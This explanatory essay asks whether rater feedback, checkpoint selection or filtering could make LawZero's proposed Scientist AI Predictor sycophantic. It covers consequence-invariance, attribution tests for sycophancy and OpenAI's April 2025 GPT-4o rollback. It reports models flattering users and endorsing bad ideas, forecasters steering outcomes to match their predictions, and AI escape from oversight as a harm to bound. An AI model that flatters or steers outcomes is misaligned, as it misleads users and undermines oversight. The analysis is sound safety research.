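# How human feedback and selection could make a truth-seeking AI predictor sycophantic again

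## What a truth-inferring predictor is, and what sycophancy would look like in one

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a system to tell people what they want to hear. Chat assistants built on large language models show it, and many researchers blame the way developers train them. One proposed remedy is a system that only estimates the probability that a statement is true. The main example is Scientist AI, a project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please humans.

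Scientist AI's Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is still mostly a proposal. LawZero was still developing the system when Canada and Germany gave it $300 million (Canadian) in September 2026, a grant covered in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and LawZero's published research list contains no results from a trained Predictor. The people who build it will choose its data, collect opinions of its answers and decide which version to release. To judge whether this could make the Predictor sycophantic, we first need to define what a sycophantic probability would be.

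### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins as a network that developers train on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The trained network imitates whatever text it is given, so it will continue a conspiracy pamphlet from the first page.

Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which they choose example answers of the kind they want and train the model to produce more like them. Next, preference training raises the probability of answers that people preferred. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict people's ratings, and the assistant is trained to score higher on those predictions. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the assistant directly on people's comparisons between answers.

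In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object to both imitation and preference training. They argue that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives, and that human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. If those people like agreement, the feedback rewards agreement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* states more bluntly that an ideal assistant should aim to please, so developers train assistants to please.

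### What goes into the Predictor and what comes out

In LawZero's example, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05, with no surrounding text or tone of voice.

A language model also computes probabilities, but they are about text, whereas the Predictor's 0.05 is supposed to be about the weather. For example, a good language model correctly gives "flat" a high probability after the words "The Flat Earth Society holds that the Earth is".

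Bengio and colleagues write Q(y | x) for the number the Predictor returns for statement y in context x. The target for that number is the posterior. Start from a prior P₀, an assignment of probabilities made before seeing any data (they suggest one that favours explanations with short descriptions). Then condition on a fixed dataset D:

target for Q(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Training minimises an objective that reaches zero only when Q equals this target on every query. The objective does not depend on what a reader thinks of the answer. Such a Predictor is called honest in a narrow sense: its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects of those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because the data are thin, the prior is bad or the computing power ran out, so a wrong answer that pleases someone is not necessarily sycophantic.

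Users never interact with Q directly. Ordinary program code, called the Scaffold, determines what to ask the Predictor and what to release. One of its checks, the Guardrail, withholds any answer whose predicted risk of a designated harm is too high. The released answer can therefore differ from Q.

### "A said X" and "X is true"

The training data contains many assertions, often false and often made to win someone over. To keep the Predictor from imitating them, the design calls for rewriting the data before training. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven results become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that someone asserted something, with the source, venue and date attached.

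Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society. Its list of frequently asked questions yields two variables:

- S: "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."
- X: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."

The dataset contains S, and S is true. It does not contain X. X is a latent variable, meaning one that the Predictor must infer, and Bayes' rule fixes how far S should move it:

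odds of X after S = odds of X before S × P(S | X) / P(S | not X)

A flat-earth society would publish that sentence whether or not it were true, so the fraction on the right is close to 1 and S barely changes the probability of X. The fraction would be far from 1 for a careful laboratory's report, because such a laboratory seldom reports an acceleration that isn't there.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine the internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained to predict the next word on that internet would repeat the sentence. After the rewriting, each copy is further evidence about the people who post it, but doesn't necessarily make the claim more probable.

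During training, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. When the record is someone's assertion that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among them. This trains the Predictor to assess the claim itself, even in fields where the data contain little besides people's assertions.

As Bengio and colleagues say, whether that practice is enough is an open question. They assume that the factual form keeps its meaning in such fields, a premise for experiments to check. If it didn't, "X is true" could come to mean "people say X" again, and the Predictor would echo common opinion through imitation, although nobody had rewarded it for pleasing anyone. From outside, this would be hard to tell from sycophancy.

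### How much agreement is too much

Researchers have used the word sycophancy for quite different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for the user's existing politics and failure to question how the user frames a situation. Most of these don't apply to a predictor that outputs only a probability, because a probability contains no comment on anyone's character. Such a predictor can be sycophantic only by shifting the probability towards what the listener wants or believes.

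A truth-inferring predictor should treat an asker's opinion as a communication act like any other, and move its posterior by as much as the opinion is worth as evidence. Sycophancy is any movement toward the opinion beyond that amount, so movement does not by itself show sycophancy. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who comes to believe a doctor's diagnosis, whom nobody would call a sycophant.

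The attribution test is meant to isolate the excess by putting the same question to the predictor twice, once with the claim attributed to the asker and once with it attributed to an equally credible stranger. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic for the statement "Extract E shortens the common cold by at least a day."

| What the context adds | Probability | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
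| No opinion | 0.20 | 1 to 4 |
| "A pharmacist believes this." | 0.33 | 1 to 2 |
| "The person asking, a pharmacist, believes this." | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

The stranger's opinion doubles the odds, which may be reasonable, since pharmacists know something about colds. The asker's opinion quadruples them, and the only visible reason for the second doubling is who is asking. Researchers usually report such shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal amounts of evidence. Each doubling here adds about 0.69.

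*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this form on language models. The models gave probabilities for how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable. One version of each prompt gave no opinion, one said that a named person believed the outcome, and one said "I believe". In all six off-the-shelf models for which the paper reports the comparison, changing the named person to "I" moved the answer further towards the opinion. The average extra shift in log-odds ran from 0.069 in Claude Haiku 4.5, which raises the odds by about 7%, to 1.163 in the smallest Llama model, which roughly triples them. GPT-4o-mini's answers moved by 0.398 in total, but 0.323 of that had already appeared with the named person, so a test without the named-person version would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

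The comparison has weaknesses. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one outsider's view may hint that the user shares it, in which case the baseline already contains some sycophancy and the test underestimates the total. It is also hard to make the user and the outsider equally credible, because asking a question can itself suggest doubt. And the test cannot detect a system that overrates everybody equally. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama on its own most Bayes-consistent answers, the extra shift towards the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift towards the named person rose from about zero to 0.657. Judged by the attribution test alone, the fine-tuning nearly removed the sycophancy, but only an independent estimate of what the named person's opinion is worth can show whether it deserved so much weight.

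Newer models show the same pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attached false claims to multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly. The models adopted an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but an apparently credible outside source swayed them far more than the user did. Whether the prompt said that the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, though both versions also said that only correctness counted, which may have muted any effect of the audience. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is ordinary updating with too much weight on one source. A Predictor could have that fault without anything like a wish to be liked.

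Their results also suggest that a model that rarely changes its answer isn't necessarily honest. Averaged over true and false suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. For suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 seldom deferred to users partly because it seldom adopted suggestions from any source. A Predictor that ignored the pharmacist altogether would also miss its target.

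### A tilt towards the asker and a tilt towards the crowd

The attribution test checks for personal sycophancy, where the answer leans towards the asker's view. Bengio and colleagues specify a stateless Predictor, whose output depends only on the current query, so everyone who sends the same query gets the same number. That number can lean towards the asker's view only if the statement or context contains that view or a clue to it, such as a political slogan. The Scaffold can therefore prevent personal sycophancy in the Predictor by leaving out information about the asker, although this would also discard the pharmacist's evidence.

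LawZero makes the stronger claim that adding "I believe" should not induce sycophancy even when the words reach the system. This follows from the design if training succeeds, but nobody has tested it on a trained Predictor.

Crowd-level sycophancy doesn't require any information about the asker. Suppose most raters enjoy hearing that coffee is good for them, and some stage of development favours answers they enjoy. The Predictor might then return 0.70 where the evidence supports 0.60, whether or not the asker drinks coffee. Comparing its answers when the claim is attributed to the asker and when it is attributed to a stranger would not detect this bias, because the answers would match.

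Other measures of personal sycophancy share the blind spot. Botas and colleagues score a model by fitting, separately for each claim,

log-odds of the answer = α + β × log-odds of the user's stance

and averaging the slopes β, multiplied by 100 for display. A score of 20 means that the answers move about a fifth as far as the user's stance does. In conversation the current flagship models ranged from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). But α is free to take any value for each claim, so a lean that all users receive equally disappears into it, and a model that told everyone the same comfortable falsehood would score zero.

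To detect a crowd-level tilt, one needs the truth or a good substitute for it. One can collect statements that later events settled, sort them by whether people would welcome them, and compare how often each group came true with the probabilities the Predictor gave. If, among statements given a probability of 0.7, the welcome ones come true 60% of the time and the unwelcome ones 80%, the Predictor leans towards good news. (These figures are also invented.) The check is slow, and it can't be used for claims that nothing will ever settle.

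### Where an approval signal can enter

An approval signal is any measure of how much people like an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a side-by-side preference or a return visit. Developers can apply one at four points:

1. In the data. If people's reactions influence which records enter the dataset, the posterior itself shifts, and a Predictor that matches it perfectly inherits the tilt.
2. In the training updates. Fine-tuning on ratings pulls Q away from the posterior.
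3. In the choice of checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a training run. No rating changes any version, but the one that people liked best is the one released.
4. In the released answers. The Scaffold can withhold or reword answers according to how people receive them, while Q stays as it was.

Any of the four could produce a crowd-level tilt. A personal tilt also requires the asker's view to reach the Predictor or the Scaffold when the question is asked. The Scientist AI design tries to block some of the four with a rule called consequence-invariance, under which training never favours a Predictor because of what happens when its answers are released.

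Nearly all the evidence on the effects of approval signals comes from language models, so it is only indirect evidence about a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues do not start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, so it would not begin with habits of deference picked up from human conversation. An assistant has those habits available before anyone rates its answers, and ratings may only need to strengthen them. We therefore can't assume that the effects would be as large in a Predictor as in assistants, though they may well go in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give more direct evidence, in which a pretrained language model is fine-tuned with the Scientist AI objective on the rewritten data and compared with the original model.

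## The Scientist AI rule against training on the consequences of answers

Bengio and colleagues do not want the Predictor's training to depend on any measurement of its answers' effects, and flattery is only one of their reasons. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. If developers rewarded a Predictor whenever its released forecasts came true, they would reward self-fulfilling forecasts along with well-informed ones. A ban on rewarding the effects of released answers would also exclude readers' ratings, which are one such effect.

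### What the rules require

Bengio and colleagues set several requirements for developers. Five of them bear on sycophancy:

- The training objective has its only minimum at the posterior, so every other Predictor scores worse.
- The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing a checkpoint may not favour or penalise a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, whether developers have observed those effects, forecast them or merely hope for them.
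- Training also satisfies a formal version of this ban, stated in terms of symmetries between possible futures.
- The prior and the dataset are neutral, meaning that developers choose them as evidence about the world and not for the effects of the resulting answers.
- Every selection step outside the Predictor, in the Scaffold, follows explicit and audited criteria.

The single minimum is the easiest of these to apply. Suppose the evidence gives probability p to the claim that coffee is good for the heart, and training uses the ordinary logarithmic loss. Raters like a high answer q, so the developers subtract a small bonus λq from the loss. The best-scoring answer is then no longer p. It satisfies

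q − p = λ q(1 − q)

With p = 0.60 and λ = 0.5 (invented figures), q is about 0.70. Any positive λ moves the minimum away from the posterior, so the requirement excludes the bonus no matter who gave the ratings or when.

The ban on consequence signals also covers some things unrelated to ratings. For example, developers may not choose between checkpoints by comparing their errors after deployment. This comparison could favour a Predictor that steers the world to match its predictions, just as the footballer would throw the match, even though it seems to measure only accuracy. Observations made after release may enter training only as ordinary records in an enlarged dataset for a later version.

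The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for example, splitting the objective into two parts, one that trains the Predictor to explain the fixed data and one that trains it to forecast what happens after deployment. The forecasts use the explanatory beliefs through a stop-gradient, a programming device that lets a calculation use a number but not change it. The Predictor could then learn that readers dislike hearing that coffee does little for the heart, but their dislike could not change its estimate of coffee's effect. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet analysed whether this construction satisfies the formal version of the ban.

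### The formal version and settled facts

The formal version relies on what Bengio and colleagues call consequence shuffling. A shuffle σ rearranges the possible worlds in such a way that the past stays as it is and every event keeps its prior probability. Reversing every future coin toss is a simple shuffle. A Predictor is consequence-invariant in the formal sense if it gives the same number for a question and for its shuffled counterpart:

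Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle σ

An objective is invariant if it gives Q and the shuffled version of Q the same score, and training must treat the two alike at each update. The exact posterior meets this requirement because it depends only on the prior and the past data, which shuffling does not change.

In the worked example, a point moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the released forecast influences the direction. Swapping left and right doesn't change the prior. A Predictor that is also invariant under this swap can't use its forecasts to draw the point to +5 from both sides, because it would also have to draw it to −5. It could still draw the point towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place.

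Shuffles don't change the past, which limits how well the definition can rule out sycophancy. Whether coffee protects the heart counts as past because that fact already influenced the medical studies in the dataset. A Predictor can therefore satisfy the definition perfectly while returning 0.70 for the claim instead of 0.60, or even 0.9 for everything. An objective with the bonus λq would also pass if the developers restricted the bonus to questions about such past facts, but a bonus for pleasant forecasts of a future coin toss would fail.

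The formal version therefore restricts steering of the future but does little to prevent pleasant errors about settled facts. Preventing those errors depends on the single minimum and, if ratings count as consequences, on the informal version of the ban. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two versions to future work and add that the formal one is hard to test from a Predictor's answers alone.

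### How the rules apply to particular developer actions

| Developer's action | Do the rules forbid it? |
| --- | --- |
| Training on users' live ratings | Yes. The ratings are consequences of deployment, and they also move the minimum. |
| Training on hired raters' scores collected before release | Yes, because the scores move the minimum. Whether they are consequences of deployment is arguable. |
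| Releasing the checkpoint that people liked best | Yes if users gave the ratings. For hired raters, only a sentence about fixed data clearly forbids it. |
| Dropping sources that people dislike | Not clearly. |
| Hiding answers that people dislike | Only if the criterion is hidden or nobody audits it. |

A developer could try to evade the rules by training the Predictor as required, declaring training finished and then fine-tuning it on live users' thumbs-ups as "product work". But Bengio and colleagues' argument concerns the process that produces the Predictor, so the fine-tuning breaks the rules if it is part of that process. If it isn't, the guarantees apply only to the model before fine-tuning, which users never interact with.

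It is harder to tell whether the rule bans training on scores from hired raters. Bengio and colleagues define the deployed Predictor by the predictions that the system releases. An answer that a contractor scores in a test room hasn't been released, so on this reading the scores are not consequences of deployment. But the ban extends to predicted consequences, and developers usually pay for such scores because they expect users to react as the raters did. Whether the ban applies then depends largely on the developers' purpose, since it concerns signals that favour a Predictor *because of* its consequences. Scores from one to five might record how much the raters enjoyed the answers or how well the answers matched a reference book, and only the enjoyment scores look like a stand-in for users' reactions.

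If raters' scores enter the training objective and measure anything other than closeness to the posterior, they move the objective's minimum away from the posterior. This holds even for raters who conscientiously judge correctness. If most of them sincerely believe that coffee protects the heart, their scores will pull the Predictor towards that belief, whether or not they want to be flattered.

The single minimum doesn't help in the same way with checkpoints, because training never reaches it exactly. Developers may therefore have several saved versions with nearly the same loss and different errors. Choosing between them by rater scores changes neither the objective nor any version of the model. The numbered requirement on training bans only signals about consequences, but in a reply to an objection, Bengio and colleagues write that checkpoint selection depends only on "fixed-data metrics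 derived from" the dataset. That sentence excludes scores that people give to a checkpoint's new answers, provided that developers treat it as binding.

Even then, a determined developer could follow the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose. Raters' opinions can legitimately enter the dataset as communication acts, and "agreement with the raters in the dataset" would then be a metric derived from fixed data. Or the developer could freeze the raters' scores and call them a static evaluation suite, which Bengio and colleagues list among the acceptable criteria for choices in the Scaffold. A tighter wording would allow only measures on which no Predictor can beat the exact posterior. The training objective meets that standard, but agreement with raters doesn't, because a Predictor that shared the raters' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

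Developers who remove the studies that people complain about change the data before any training signal exists. The Predictor then learns the posterior for the remaining data, and its loss can fall to zero despite the missing studies. This violates the spirit of the neutrality requirement, but the requirement doesn't include a test. Bengio and colleagues exclude data engineered to bring about a particular effect from their analysis, and they think such engineering would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. That is more convincing for an elaborate harmful plan than for a mild tilt, which a team can introduce without any plan by removing whatever draws complaints.

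The data must also be informative, which means that in the limit the dataset must reveal as much about the causes at work in the world as the observable variables could. But a statement counts as directly observable only if the collection process has some chance of selecting it. A source that developers exclude permanently from the start may therefore not count as observable, and its absence wouldn't break the requirement. Deleting a source between versions would depart from the scheme, however, because each new dataset is supposed to contain the old one and add to it.

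A filter that hides unwelcome answers would be part of the Scaffold, where the design permits decisions based on consequences. The Guardrail, for example, checks for whatever harms the designers designate. Bengio and colleagues require the criteria to be explicit and audited. Their examples of acceptable criteria are the training objective, calibration on the dataset, fixed evaluations and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. They don't present the list as complete, and they neither include nor rule out user satisfaction. A secret filter for upsetting answers would break the rule, but one that the developers had documented and shown to an auditor might comply. The paper doesn't specify who the auditor should be.

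The Scaffold also has to choose when a forecast influences its own outcome. Suppose the Predictor must estimate the chance of a run on a bank. If the system publishes 0.05, depositors stay calm and 0.05 is about right. If it publishes 0.90, they rush to withdraw and 0.90 is about right. Bengio and colleagues require a released forecast q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where "do" marks an intervention: the Predictor must still endorse the number after taking into account the effect of publishing it. Here both numbers pass, and the Scaffold may prefer the safer one. This is an unusual case in which the welcome answer costs no accuracy, so a preference for it would not be sycophantic in the sense used here. The danger is that a developer who has built a preference for welcome forecasts applies it where only one answer is right.

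### What the safety bound covers

The central theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They count a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers.

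Next, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Two quantities matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialisation, when the network is still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

The bound is

probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound holds because, within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the initial share, and the initial share is at most R_shell. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed C_bad times R_shell. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000 (invented figures), the probability would be at most one in a million.

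The argument therefore depends on whether the two quantities are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio's intuition for R_shell, given in the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is that predictors that behave like agents occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The theorem paper illustrates this with a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 initially healthy users, the Guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations, or 10,000 turns in all, each time in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to convey scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

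Consequence-invariance affects C_bad. Because no training signal rewards harmful outcomes, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if something the optimiser responds to, such as the size of the gradients, happened to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues propose to test this by sampling random and trained networks and searching the same loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

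### Why the bound misses mild agreeableness

The theorem barely applies to a Predictor that slightly overestimates the probability of welcome claims. If its estimate for coffee is 0.10 too high, that error is unlikely to contribute to any event on the designers' list of serious harms, so the Predictor isn't dangerous in the defined sense.

The designers could choose a mild event for H, such as "users come away a little too optimistic about their habits". The bound would still hold, but R_shell would no longer be tiny, so the bound would probably be useless. A random network makes haphazard errors, and there is no reason to expect fewer networks to lean slightly towards welcome answers than away from them. A strong lean across thousands of statements would be rare if the errors were independent, but in a neural network they aren't. A single learned association, for instance between cheerful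 wording and truth, can tilt thousands of answers at once without anything coordinating them. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate of rarity can break down if the relevant errors lie in directions where the Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

A mild tilt raises the loss only slightly. When the posterior is 0.60, an answer of 0.60 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.673, and an answer of 0.70 has a loss of 0.696, about 3% more. At 0.65 the extra loss is 0.005, roughly a quarter of the extra loss at 0.70, because for small tilts the extra loss shrinks with the square of the tilt. Training does push against the tilt, but the push weakens as the tilt shrinks, and it competes with everything else the network could improve.

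The protection against a tilt therefore depends on the argument that the Predictor will be accurate. Bengio and colleagues assume, without proving it, that with enough computation Q comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users actually ask. If so, any fixed tilt away from the posterior eventually disappears on nearly all of those questions. They don't say how fast Q converges, so we can't say how large a tilt would remain in a Predictor of a given size. And if the data bias the posterior itself, a Predictor that converges to it will have the same bias.

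They also derive a property called epistemic caution, which concerns answers that are confident when the posterior isn't. It doesn't count a lean from 0.60 to 0.70 in the coffee example as a failure. An answer fails only if it leaves the opposite answer less than half the probability that the posterior leaves it. The posterior for coffee leaves 0.40, so an answer would have to exceed 0.80 to fail.

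Bengio and colleagues propose testing the Predictor's grasp of meaning with items such as paraphrases, contradictions, and pairs of questions that differ only in using the factual or the communication-act form. These tests could reveal that "X is true" has drifted towards "people say X". To detect a bias towards welcome answers, experimenters would also have to sort the test statements by how welcome they are.

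### LawZero's claim, and who has to keep the rules

LawZero claims that its pipeline produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", and the case for this is better than the gaps above may suggest. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names two sources of unwanted goals, and the design addresses each separately. Rewriting the data is meant to keep the AI from imitating human drives, and consequence-invariance is meant to keep it from pursuing approval. The Predictor also doesn't start with an assistant's habits of deference.

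The Predictor can still make errors, but its training objective penalises them in either direction. If it happens to flatter coffee drinkers, the flattery doesn't improve its score, so more data and computation should gradually remove it. Training an assistant on human preferences, by contrast, may reward the same flattery. This difference would matter even if the first Predictors were noticeably biased. In an April 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio told Wiblin that training a system to be honest "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed".

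This is plausible for a Predictor whose developers keep every rule, though it rests on argument and not on measurements of a trained system. But even with a good objective, developers still have to decide which checkpoint to use, which sources to exclude and which answers to withhold. The objective also doesn't stop anyone from adding a later stage of training. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model that only predicts text has no goals as a predictor, but that people can easily give it some through scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They give no reason to think these methods would fail on the Predictor's network.

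*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes this objection to the 2025 version of the proposal, calling the absence of goal-giving scaffolding "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact". It is a weak source, a draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models. But the point holds without it, because the requirements describe how developers must behave, and a set of trained weights can't enforce them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises the broader concern that the approach would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

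LawZero partly concedes the objection. In its announcement of the paper, it describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. It also limits the case to the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, which excludes deliberate misuse by people.

Another, better reply is that the rules make a breach recognisable. Training on user ratings is standard practice for an ordinary assistant but would be a violation for a Scientist AI. An auditor who found user ratings in a Scientist AI's training code could identify the violation without measuring whether the answers had become more flattering. Bengio and colleagues think it should be possible to write an objective that is consequence-invariant by construction, so that an auditor could check this by reading the objective.

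This works well for the objective and the updates, and for checkpoints if developers record how they chose them. It works much less well for excluded sources and withheld answers, where the rules don't draw a clear line. It also requires letting someone other than the developer look.

Commercial use would create pressure to break these rules even if nobody turned the Predictor into a chat assistant. LawZero expects it to serve as a Guardrail for other companies' AI agents, and the technology site BGR pointed out that this will work only if those companies choose to deploy it. They won't welcome estimates that lead the Guardrail to block their agents' actions. Customers will complain about blocked actions, sometimes rightly, because some of the alarms will be false. The rules would allow developers to check the complaints and record confirmed mistakes as evidence for a later version, but not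 to train the Predictor to receive fewer complaints.

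## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, is the best-documented case of a developer releasing a more sycophantic model because users liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Newspapers later added details from employees.

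### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Some users tested how far it would go. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill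 the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery but left the model unchanged. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the previous version, from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March update had made the model better at mathematics, science and coding.

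### Thumbs in the reward

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. After supervised fine-tuning, it applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

The April update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight the clicks received.

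A simple calculation can illustrate how changes that look harmless one at a time might do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' reactions put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the candid answer leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

With 60% of the weight on it, the candid answer trails:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

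If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to users' reactions (an invented figure), each would pass when tested alone, but together they would make training favour flattery. When the answer is a probability, there is no such tipping point. Even a small bonus for welcome answers moves the best-scoring probability a little, as the coffee example showed.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and the company wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that teams inside the company found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI did not report repeating the training without the clicks, which would have tested their effect directly.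 Controlled studies of fine-tuning on ratings are better evidence for the size of the effect.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between answers before it added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Willison (2025) expressed surprise that the company apparently hadn't used thumbs data in this way before. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal account of the company's strategy published in December 2025, describes the earlier training. People involved in it told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Some employees had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.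 This earlier training may explain why the March version was already sycophantic, though nobody has shown that it does.

### The user trial

Before the April release, engineers trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups within a small share of users and comparing the results. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

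Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. They considered it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, and that it had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their opinion alone. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

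OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how specific the warning was. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified sycophancy as the problem, rather than only sensing that something was wrong.

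We don't know how large HH's advantage was. OpenAI published no numbers from the trial, and the Times gives only the direction of the results. Someone who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the rise in daily users was a "wow" bump, but the remark was about training on user feedback in general, so we can't use it to estimate how many extra visits HH got.

A sycophantic version could have won the trial even if OpenAI had never put thumbs data into the reward. Candidates can differ in agreeableness for many reasons, including chance, memory features and the mix of data. If users like the more agreeable version, it wins whatever the reason. But the trial only compares the versions that training produces. Without the thumbs data, the most agreeable candidate might have been only slightly more sycophantic than the March version, and Model Behavior might have had nothing to object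 to.

OpenAI had also used people's preferences to choose a training method. Schechner and colleagues report that pre-release versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user feedback improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep using the feedback in later updates. A Scientist AI developer who compared two training recipes by users' preferences would let approval influence the Predictor before there were any checkpoints to choose between.

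### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the company's research on mirroring and emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users, so a flattering answer to an ordinary user who wanted praise for a business plan would pass.

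OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI still had none.

The A/B test was also a poor safeguard, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The update had already trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so a good result might only have meant that the training had worked. To find out whether the answers were better or just more pleasant, OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on what users liked.

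Tests of a Predictor could fail in a similar way even if they measured accuracy. In the invented example from earlier, welcome statements given a probability of 0.7 come true 60% of the time, and unwelcome ones 80%. If a test contains equal numbers of each, 70% of the statements come true overall, and the Predictor looks perfectly calibrated.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did
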